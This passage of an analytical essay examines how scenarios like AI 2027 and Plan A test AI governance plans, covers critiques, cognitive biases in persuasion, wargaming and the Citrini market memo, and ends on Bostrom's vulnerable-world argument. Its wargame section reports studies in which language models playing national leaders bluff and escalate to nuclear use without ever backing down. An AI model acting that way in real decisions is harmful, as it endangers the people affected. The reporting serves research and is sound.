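Working through what happens next exposes weaknesses in other proposals. One is to make companies legally liable for harm done by their AI. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must choose between continuing with an AI it doesn't trust and risking that a rival two months behind will catch up. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice, though liability might still work well against ordinary misuse. Another proposal is to win the race against China, but this doesn't specify what the government should do if an American company wins by a year. It could sabotage China's data centres, sell China access or simply enjoy a year of growth.

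The authors also ask at each step whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that nobody in the story is ignoring an obvious way to get more of what they want. A treaty story in which neither side looks for loopholes fails this test. One reader objected that real leaders act on pride and whim, so a story in which they all follow their incentives will get some of them wrong. The authors accept that people don't always act in their own interests, but they want the writer to explain why when a character doesn't.

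Passing these tests proves little, because a plausible story may only show that its author is resourceful, as with the novelist's secret treaty. But a plan that nobody can turn into a plausible story has a serious problem. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A blueprint isn't enough to win the contract, but it's reasonable to reject a builder who can't draw one.

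### Who decides what Beijing wants?

Alexander says that Plan A makes America wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals "still have to behave in believable ways". That is fair for a recommendation to American policymakers, since it concerns what they should do. But the same people write both the American proposal and the Chinese answer, so nothing in the story would correct a mistaken view of what Beijing wants.

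Friedman disagrees. He accepts that both governments could fear uncontrolled AI, but says a shared fear doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who sees whose research or who inspects military sites. The concessions that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make Washington refuse.

Better inspections wouldn't help with this, as a simple calculation shows. In the scenario, the United States gets 35% of the world's computing power and robots, China gets 20%, and everyone else shares the rest. That gives the United States 64% of the two countries' combined share and China 36%. Suppose the United States would accept no less than 60% of the combined share and China no less than half. Their minimum demands add up to 110%, so no division satisfies both, however well each can monitor the other. If China would settle for 35%, many divisions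 would work. An author can write either minimum for China into the story without knowing which is closer to the truth.

*Plan A* seems to assume that Chinese leaders will agree once they see what is at stake. Friedman replies that they might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control. This objection is better than saying the two countries will never agree, because it identifies a belief that people who know Chinese politics could debate. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi accepts that it would be hard to find terms that suit both sides, but he points out that many peace treaties contain concessions that looked impossible until shortly before the parties signed.

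Other critics named people who had no say in the story. One question was whether Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in their country, when Canada was chosen because the United States could easily seize them. A reader of AI Futures Project's blog wondered why a frightened American government wouldn't just take over the AI companies. Something close to this happens under Plan B instead, where the major American labs merge into one project that the president ultimately controls. Friedman warns that valuable data centres within easy reach of an enemy could tempt either side to strike first, or to destroy them after a false alarm.

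Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who advised the project, criticised the form of Plan A, which he called an optimistic forecast. He argued that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. For example, it's unclear whether they want people to hand power to AI in 2040 or merely expect it. Larsen pointed him to a supplement that separates the two. Ngo also thought that the story treats a race with China as the natural state of affairs and neglects domestic politics. Larsen answered that people in Washington already talk about a race.

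Four weeks after publishing Plan A, the group wrote that in reality it might be good to start with regulation in the United States and build up to an international deal, which is closer to Ngo's view. China learns a great deal from American models, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The recommendation therefore did not depend on the order of events in the story, where diplomacy came first.

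The economics drew some of the sharpest criticism. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute said that growth of 50% in a single year looked like "science fantasy". He may be right, but inspectors could still count chips if the economy grew at 5%. Slower growth would do more damage to the promised payments to citizens, and perhaps to the public's patience with the deal. The authors had foreseen this problem, noting that a scenario doesn't show which details the argument needs and can shift debate to minor ones.

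### Twelve steps at 90%

Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A, which Zvi quotes, was that "too many low probability things have to go right for this to work out". The arithmetic behind this reaction is simple. Suppose that a scenario has twelve steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones did. The chance that all twelve happen is

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28, or 28%.

Each of the twelve steps is very likely, but at least one of them is probably wrong. Adding a thirteenth step can only lower the probability that the whole scenario is right, although a more detailed scenario often feels more believable.

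This objection is strong against a prediction but weaker against a story that tests a plan, because the plan may not need all twelve steps. Some steps don't matter to the plan. If the president proposes the deal in March instead of June, the plan is unaffected, even though the story is wrong. Other steps can be replaced. If the Canadians refuse the data centres, China might build them in another country or accept a remote switch. Suppose there is an even chance of finding a way round any step that fails. Each step then has a 95% chance of either succeeding or being replaced, and the chance of getting to the end rises to 0.95¹², or 54%.

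A test can also be useful when the story it uses never happens. A fire drill might assume that the fire starts in the kitchen at ten in the morning. Hardly any real fire will start that way, but the drill can still reveal that the back door is locked. Similarly, the exercise revealed that the group was missing verification equipment, which was true however unlikely the rest of the story was.

Hobbhahn similarly concluded that the long list of requirements showed how hard the problem was, and that Plan A was still the best plan available. A plan with many unlikely steps can still be better than its rivals, which may have unlikely steps too. Plan D needs no treaty, but it does need companies racing at nearly full speed to keep control of what they build. The authors' estimates of the chance that companies would succeed range from 10% to 55%, well below their figures for Plan A.

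Still, anyone who wants to start a plan has to consider what happens if it fails halfway. According to Friedman, Plan A's own analysis gives about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be a little over 6% a year, or 73% over twenty years. That helps explain why Plan A would use the pause quickly instead of making it permanent, and why it calls for the new chips to be destroyed if the pause ends early.

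### How *AI 2027* has fared

Plan A responds to critics who complained that *AI 2027* described a disaster without telling anyone how to avoid it. Other criticism was technical. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the models behind the forecast. One model extended a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total. The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years, whether AI starts out able to do a minute's work or a day's. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, and the group later replaced it.

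The forecast has held up better than the curve. Alexander says *AI 2027* correctly predicted that coding agents would take over quickly in early 2026. Kokotajlo says that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted, and that task lengths seem to be growing faster than a steady exponential, though AI has become too good for the benchmark to show this clearly. Hamamoto reports that in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, the group judged that the world was moving about 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027*. At that pace, an event that *AI 2027* placed two years after its own publication would happen after 27 to 34 months, between the middle of 2027 and early 2028.

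AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier, most recently earlier. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to Hamamoto, he told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that there was about a 50% chance that AI would automate all AI research by the end of 2028. That is later than the 2027 date in *AI 2027* but earlier than the 2030 date that Plan A assumes.

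In Plan A, the president makes the deal in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise become fully automated. If Kokotajlo's estimate is right, there is about an even chance that automation will come first and the deal will be too late to prevent it. According to Alexander, the equipment for inspecting data centres would take another one to two years to get ready. A government that wanted to follow the plan would do well to start earlier than the president does in the story, which is another argument for starting with regulation at home.

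The group's record shows that it is good at extending trends in what AI can do and what it earns. That record is weaker evidence for the claim that Beijing would accept a deal in 2029, because the claim doesn't extend any trend and nobody has tested the group on many questions like it.

### Several futures side by side

A single story can lead its readers and authors to prepare for only one future. Plan A calls this perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario, and recommends policies that would also work in other plausible worlds.

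The UK Government Office for Science took a different approach in its 2023 AI scenarios for 2030, describing five futures without favouring any of them. They include futures in which highly capable AI behaves unpredictably, AI disrupts the workforce, or AI disappoints. The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how people use it and how well countries get on. The Centre for Future Generations did something similar with its five scenarios. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends this approach for AI governance because neither experts nor forecasters can reliably predict which future is coming.

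An official can use a set of different scenarios to compare policies, which someone who had read only Plan A might never do. Inspecting huge data centres is valuable in a future where only huge data centres can produce dangerous AI. It does little good where people can run dangerous models on small computers, and is mostly a waste of money where AI proves less capable than expected. Requiring companies to report serious accidents is less powerful in the first future but useful in more of them.

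Describing several futures leaves less room for detail in each. A government that describes five futures in a few pages each doesn't have to say who builds the inspectors' equipment, or when, so it may never notice that nobody has built it. Five futures also aren't five pieces of evidence, or a fair sample of what could happen. The Centre for Future Generations showed its drafts to an independent group of experts, but it also sought feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. When several sets of scenarios include a race between the United States and China, that may be partly because the people who wrote them talked to each other.

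### Giving the parts to other people

Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, remarked that nobody, however careful, can list the things that would never occur to him. Another player can think of some of them. If someone else plays Beijing, the person who wrote the American proposal does not also decide China's response. The AI Futures Project runs similar games and finds them useful because each player pursues the goals of a single role.

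Intelligence Rising is the best-known game about AI strategy. Players form teams representing governments and technology companies. They choose what to research, which policies to adopt and whom to make agreements with, and facilitators decide what happens as a result. Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox described its early versions in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), after more than thirty events of 3 to 70 participants. They meant the game to explore possible futures and to train people who work on AI.

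*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games. Races between the teams were destabilising. International agreements repeatedly emerged and then came under strain. Cybersecurity was often very important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

The agreements are the most interesting result to compare with Hardin's herders and the 2013 race model, whose players had no way to negotiate. When people playing rivals could negotiate, they did try to make deals. But players who sign up for an afternoon about the risks of AI may be more willing to cooperate than a cabinet is, and they don't risk losing an election. The findings also rest on what facilitators noticed, and facilitators aren't neutral observers of a game whose outcome they help shape.

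Human experts are expensive and hard to assemble, so some researchers have tried language models as players. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were similar to the experts' in much of their general approach, but could be more aggressive and varied by model. The models were also poor at imitating a team's discussion. The players they wrote hardly disagreed, which the researchers called a "farcical harmony", and describing those players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

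That is a serious defect in a substitute for a cabinet meeting, where the defence minister and the finance minister may want opposite things. The models in that study are now very old, but newer ones have had other problems. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three more recent models against each other as leaders of nuclear powers. The models bluffed, and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. In almost every game at least one of them used nuclear weapons, and none ever chose to give in or withdraw. Real leaders sometimes back down, as Nikita Khrushchev did over Cuba in 1962. A researcher who tested Plan A with players like these might conclude that no deal was possible, when the test had shown only that these models don't concede.

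One of Payne's models, GPT-5.2, was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. The designer chose to set that deadline, just as designers of AI games choose which technologies the players can discover, how long each turn lasts and whether anyone can see a rival cheating. If the rules let the first team to build superintelligence win outright, the players will probably race. That would be a sensible response to the rules, but it would be little evidence of whether the rules are realistic.

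Designers can make use of this by changing one rule at a time. The negotiation at the centre of Plan A would suit such an experiment. Twenty pairs of teams could play it, with former American officials on one side and specialists in Chinese policy on the other, all free to walk away. Half the pairs would start from the scenario's division of computing power, 35% to 20%, and half from an equal one. If the equal division produced many more agreements, Friedman's worry about who gets what would look well founded. If all twenty pairs refused to sign, believers in the deal would need to explain the result, because even if such teams agreed only 15% of the time, all twenty pairs would refuse in only about one in 26 such experiments.

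## Why do stories persuade beyond the evidence they carry?

Psychologists have studied for half a century how stories persuade, including why extra detail makes a scenario more believable. In February 2026, a fictional memo about AI may have triggered some of these effects on Wall Street.

### A reason for the break with Moscow

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland in 1983. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

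Every future that contains both events also contains the break, so the pair can't be more likely than the break alone. Psychologists call the mistake of thinking otherwise the conjunction fallacy. The extra detail seems to persuade people by supplying a cause. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation. One group ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee for any reason, and another ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. The second group gave the higher ranking.

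A story about an AI treaty can work the same way. The claim that Beijing hides a data centre sounds like a bare accusation until the story adds that a leaked memo convinced Beijing that Washington was cheating. The added detail makes the claim sound plausible, although it excludes every future in which Beijing cheats for some other reason. Yudkowsky applied the forecasters' result to futurists in *Conjunction Fallacy*, asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds.

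The Istanbul forecasters have a partial defence. Each saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. For someone who had never considered an invasion of Poland, the longer version may have offered an insight in Wei Dai's sense, and so a good reason to raise the estimate. The two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth.

That defence doesn't apply to people who see both statements. Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to rank, by likelihood, possible results for the tennis champion Björn Borg if he reached the 1981 Wimbledon final. 72% ranked losing the first set and winning the match above losing the first set.

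People make fewer of these mistakes when they count cases. When asked for percentages, 65% of one group of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. That error rate was 25% among students who instead estimated numbers out of 100 men, and 11% when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that counting makes many such biases disappear, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. These results suggest that counting helps a lot but doesn't always eliminate the mistake. A reader of the treaty story could picture 100 futures, ask in how many of them Beijing cheats, and then ask how many of those involve a leaked memo.

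### Imagining an election, reading about a murder

Picturing an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking students to explain the victory as well made no further difference. In the second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's record didn't change.

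The students had learned nothing about voters or football. Carroll's explanation was that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes a similar problem. After specialists worked through detailed scenarios for a country's future, the probabilities they gave to a full set of alternatives added up to more than 100%. Each future had become more believable to them, but they hadn't lowered their estimates for the others to compensate.

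Stories add characters and suspense to the evidence they carry. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) studied "transportation", the feeling of being lost in a story. In their first experiment, 97 students read a story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. Some read it laid out as a newspaper report and others as a short story from a fiction magazine. The students then answered questions about how common such attacks are, how much freedom psychiatric patients should have, and how absorbed they had been in the story.

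Readers who were more absorbed in the story thought violence was more common. In the first three experiments, with 97, 69 and 274 participants, they differed from less absorbed readers by about 0.3 to 0.4 of a standard deviation. They also found fewer false notes in the story. Labeling the story as fact or fiction made almost no difference to what readers believed.

Comparing more and less absorbed readers doesn't show how much the story changed anyone's mind, because people who are already frightened may be more easily absorbed by a frightening story. Green and Brock tested whether prior beliefs predicted absorption by measuring 50 students' beliefs weeks beforehand, and found that they didn't. In their fourth experiment, with 258 participants, instructions that made readers less absorbed also weakened the story's effect on their beliefs.

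In a 2016 meta-analysis, Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard pooled 37 comparisons covering 7,376 people and found a correlation of 0.17 between reading or watching a story and holding beliefs that fit it. If the two groups are the same size, a randomly chosen reader would hold a more story-friendly belief than a randomly chosen non-reader about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if stories had no effect. The effect is modest, and a single story won't convert most of its readers. Green and Appel (2024) describe people as changed "at least temporarily", which leaves open how much of the effect lasts.

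Stories can also teach people false information. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, ran three experiments in which people read short stories containing true and false statements about the world, then took a general knowledge test. Readers used answers from the stories on the test, including wrong ones. They knew they were using the stories, but reading the stories made them more likely to think they had known those answers before the experiment.

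*Learning errors from fiction* (2006) found that warning students that fiction contains errors didn't make them rely on it less. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people repeated a story's errors even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest level of confidence. So if a scenario about a treaty gives a wrong figure for how many chips an inspector can count in a day, some readers may later remember the figure as something they always knew, even if the first page says the scenario is invented.

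### Philosophers and the trolley

Professional philosophers work with invented cases for a living, which might make their judgements steadier. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) with more than 300 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy. In one pair of cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path.

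People who read about the push first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order of the cases swayed philosophers about as much as it swayed other academics and the general public. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had some participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issues in question were no less susceptible.

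Suppose a group of AI policy experts is discussing a rival lab's promise to stop training. If they have just read about a lab that broke its word, they may trust the rival less than if they had read about one that kept it. They may then adopt a general rule about trusting rivals. An organiser could test for this effect by giving half the group the cases in reverse order and comparing the two halves' judgements. If the halves disagree, the group's average judgement partly depends on the order of the cases.

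The experiments concern moral judgements, and an arms inspector's forecasts might be more reliable because she has seen which of her past forecasts were wrong. But no one has had that kind of practice forecasting international halts to AI.

### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) online, written with Alap Shah as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from a peak near 8,000 in October 2026. Workers' share of national income has dropped from 56% in 2024 to 46%. House prices in San Francisco are down 11% in a year, and people are beginning to doubt the safety of $13 trillion in mortgages.

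The cause is a feedback loop. Companies use AI to replace office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. The workers they lay off spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut staff too. According to the memo, this loop has "no natural brake".

Much of the text looks like evidence. It includes invented headlines about real companies from Bloomberg, Reuters and the *Financial Times*, with dates and percentages. A friend of the writers loses a $180,000 job at Salesforce and ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. The preface calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction", and the ending says that some of it certainly won't happen. The experiments on labels and warnings suggest that neither statement did much to weaken the essay's effect.

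Two days later, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities replied in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). He pointed out that unemployment was 4.28% and that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. He added that economists struggle to forecast employment two months ahead. The unemployment and job-posting figures are a weak objection to a story about 2028, especially one in which the economy still looks healthy in late 2026, but they do count against its claim that mass layoffs began in early 2026.

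Flight's arguments about the loop are stronger. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his argument that replacing office workers on this scale would take vastly more computing power, which would become more expensive as demand rose and so slow the replacement. For example, a company will use an AI that does a task for $20 instead of a person who charges $30, but it will keep the person if the AI's price rises to $35.

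He also argued that the money saved on wages doesn't vanish. In one of the essay's examples, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Workers lose $30 million, AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners or, through lower prices, to its customers. Suppose the workers would have spent 90% of their lost pay, or $27 million. Total spending falls by $12 million if the recipients spend or invest only half of the $30 million, but it doesn't fall if they spend or invest 90%.

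Flight said that the scenario requires workers' income to collapse completely and the owners of capital to spend nothing. That overstates what it requires, since a large enough shortfall in spending could cause a recession. But in the scenario technology companies are still spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, even if much of that money goes to chipmakers in Taiwan and Korea. Other critics accepted a milder version of the scenario. Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst, pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period of early British industrialisation when output per person grew while wages stagnated.

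### Did the essay move the market?

On 23 February 2026, the S&P 500 lost 1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 1.7%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the fall may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

Other events could also explain the drop in stocks. President Trump had announced on Saturday that he was raising a new global tariff from 10% to 15%. In the Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, Choe (2026) attributed the drop to the tariff and fear of AI competitors, and didn't mention the essay. Investors were also worried about a possible war between the United States and Iran, according to Shah (2026) in *Risks…But Not On the Cyclical Outlook*. Fear of AI had also moved the market before Citrini's essay appeared. On 12 February, ten days earlier,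 the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt, Fortune (2026) reported.

If the essay caused the fall, we would expect the companies it names to have fallen most. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, wrote that many of them "tanked" and gave IBM, CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler as examples, but the essay mentions none of the four. The table lists some of the day's falls and other news that might explain them.

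| Company | Fall on 23 February | Does the essay name it? | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | No | Anthropic said its AI could help modernise old COBOL software, an IBM business |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | No | A new Anthropic tool finds security flaws |
| KKR | 8.9% | Yes | Worries about investment firms after Blue Owl restricted withdrawals |
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes | The new tariff, which affected the whole market |
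| Ares Management | 7.0% | No | The same worries as KKR |
| Blue Owl | 3.4% | Yes | Its own restrictions on withdrawals |

American Express is the best candidate because the essay describes it as the card company that AI hurts most, and Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) linked the fall in its shares to the essay's warning. The investment firms are less helpful because Ares, which the essay doesn't name, fell less than KKR but twice as far as Blue Owl.

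The timing is also inconclusive. Sosnick (2026) noted in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose. That would be odd if most traders had read the essay on Sunday and believed it, though many may not have seen it until later.

Economists usually handle such questions with an event study, which compares a share's movement after some news with what a statistical model would have predicted without it. But Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, show that errors in the model can badly distort the answer, especially in volatile periods or when the timing of the news is related to market conditions. Both problems apply here, because the market was nervous and Citrini wrote about AI when investors were already anxious about it. The essay probably added to the fall in a few shares, but nobody can say with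 much confidence how much of the 822 points it explains.

Even if it explained all of them, that would tell us little about unemployment in 2028. A fall in share prices measures how far a story influenced investors. The fall is evidence for the story only to the extent that investors checked the story against something they knew, and a frightened investor may sell because she expects others to sell. Exposure to a story can also make financial judgement worse. Ba, Ndiaye and colleagues (2024), in *Mispricing Narratives after Social Unrest*, asked people to predict how shares in companies that supply the police would perform. Reading about the context of the protests against the police made their predictions less accurate, while information about the companies' products made them more accurate.

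*AI 2027* gained political influence when Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read it, but that did not make its forecast any more likely to be right.

### Stories that change what they describe

A story can become true because people act on it. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because of a rumour that it is about to fail. Customers hurry to withdraw their money, and no bank keeps enough cash to pay them all at once. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

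Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised a similar concern about AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that talk of a race can be dangerous even if nobody is seriously racing, because it makes countries see each other's progress as a threat and discourages them from working together. If governments then start racing, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety.

Whether a story can create a race depends on what the players want. In the altered version of the earlier payoff table, a developer gets 3 if both are cautious, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for being cautious alone. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability *p*, caution is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so caution is better when *p* is above one half. A story that lowers A's estimate of *p* from 60% to 40% is therefore enough to make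 A race, and once B sees this, B should race too. In the original table, the story changes nothing because both would race anyway.

The Cold War provides some evidence that a mistaken story can contribute to a real arms race. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles, fewer than the United States had. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its force until it had more land-based missiles than the United States. But these events don't show how much of the build-up the story caused, because the US Air Force wanted even more missiles than it got and the Soviet Union had its own reasons to catch up.

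The evidence about AI is even harder to interpret, because talk of a race may result from an actual race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves noted that the language partly reflected China's announced ambitions and real competition for researchers. A better test would give officials the same facts about a rival's AI programme, describe the situation to half of them as a race and to the other half as a shared safety problem, then have them negotiate a deal.

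A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts, which removes much of the evidence that would have shown it was needed. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent enormous sums on repairs, and very little went wrong. Sceptics noticed that countries that had done less also had few problems, and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Defenders replied that those countries benefited from software that others had already repaired.

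Citrini's essay is meant to fail in this way. It ends by reminding readers that they are still in February 2026 and have time to act. If governments respond and unemployment stays low, supporters will be able to say that the essay worked and critics that it was wrong from the start, and the unemployment rate alone won't show who is right.

### When a vivid story helps

Avoiding stories can also distort how people judge risk, because without a vivid example they can give a danger too little weight. Many people buy flood insurance after a flood and drop it a few years later, although the river is as dangerous as before. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* proposes that people give more weight to unlikely events when they can easily imagine examples. If so, people may neglect a disaster that has never happened, such as losing control of advanced AI, because they find it hard to picture.

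Suppose the real chance of some disaster is 5%, and an official who has never thought about it acts as though it were 0.5%. A frightening story raises her estimate to 8%. She now overestimates the danger, but she is much closer to the truth. If the real chance were 0.1%, the same story would have moved her estimate from five times too high to eighty times too high. She can't tell from the story which of these has happened. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and help show that something is feasible, but warned against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

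In June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. As the journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. The following year, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The film contained no evidence about the Pentagon's computers, but it prompted Reagan to ask Vessey, who was able to investigate them.

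Citrini's readers can do something similar, because the essay describes what should happen before its crisis. In the essay, new unemployment claims reach 487,000 a week in the third quarter of 2027, mostly from office workers, and lenders to software companies start to suffer large defaults. A finance ministry could track both now and decide in advance which figures would make it take the essay more or less seriously.

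## How can a reader tell when a story has built in its conclusion?

Labels and warnings do little to protect readers from a vivid story, so it helps to have a routine for taking one apart:

1. State the exact claim, and whether it is that something is coherent, possible, feasible, likely or desirable.
2. Rewrite the story as a list of premises and a conclusion.
3. Mark each premise that holds only because the author says so.
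4. Change those stipulations one at a time and see whether the conclusion changes too.
5. Write the opposite story, taking just as much care over it.
6. Find the premise that decides between the two stories and look for real evidence about it.
7. Work out how far all this should move your belief.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a good test case because it uses vivid stories to support a conclusion about how the world should be governed.

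### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck. He adds that people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

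To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom changes a fact of physics. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Bostrom's Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If he and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban research in nuclear physics, idle physicists wonder about the reason for the ban. Some of them work it out, and one of them talks. After a few cities are destroyed, the government confiscates glass and batteries, raids homes and shoots people who hide the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear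 civil wars until nobody is able to build a bomb any more.

### A claim with an "unless" in it

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

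- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

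Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it's false. He concludes that the danger gives us a "pro tanto" reason, meaning one that other considerations could outweigh, to build much stronger policing and global governance. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of these measures and warns readers not to infer that they are small.

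These qualifications are easy to lose. Futurism reported that Bostrom argues mass government surveillance "will be necessary" to stop a technology from destroying humanity, which leaves out the "if". Other critics keep the "if" and still object. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* assumes that the urn contains black balls, but doubts that worldwide surveillance would help. It is fair to challenge Bostrom on this, because his summary for policymakers says that a general ability to handle such inventions would require worldwide surveillance.

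### What the urn takes for granted

The table sets out the argument's premises and how Bostrom supports each.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| The urn contains a black ball | None; this is the hypothesis |
| People will keep drawing until they reach it | Assumed, if research continues |
| Nobody can recognise it in advance or put it back | Built into the image of the urn |
| Somebody will use it | Argued from the variety of human motives |
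| Only much stronger policing and global governance could reliably prevent that | Argued by finding fault with the alternatives |

The urn does show that having drawn no black balls so far is only weak evidence that later draws will be safe. Suppose that one invention in 10,000 is a black ball. A civilization then has a 37% chance of making 10,000 inventions without drawing one, so surviving that long would not be very surprising. But it would still have a 63% chance of drawing one in its next 10,000 inventions.

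The chance that humanity draws a black ball depends on how many of the balls are black. If there is one black ball among a million and humanity draws another 20,000, the chance of drawing it is 2%. With a hundred black balls, the chance of drawing at least one is 87%. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, thinks that most possible technologies will never be discovered, because there are far too many to search. But he also points out that people who want weapons use their understanding of nature to look in the most promising places, rather than searching at random.

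The premise that nobody can put a ball back is true of knowledge, but people can sometimes agree to stop using what they know. Chemists still know how to make chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but countries phased them out under the Montreal Protocol, as Bostrom mentions in a note. A reader who pictures a ball that can never go back may forget that such agreements are possible.

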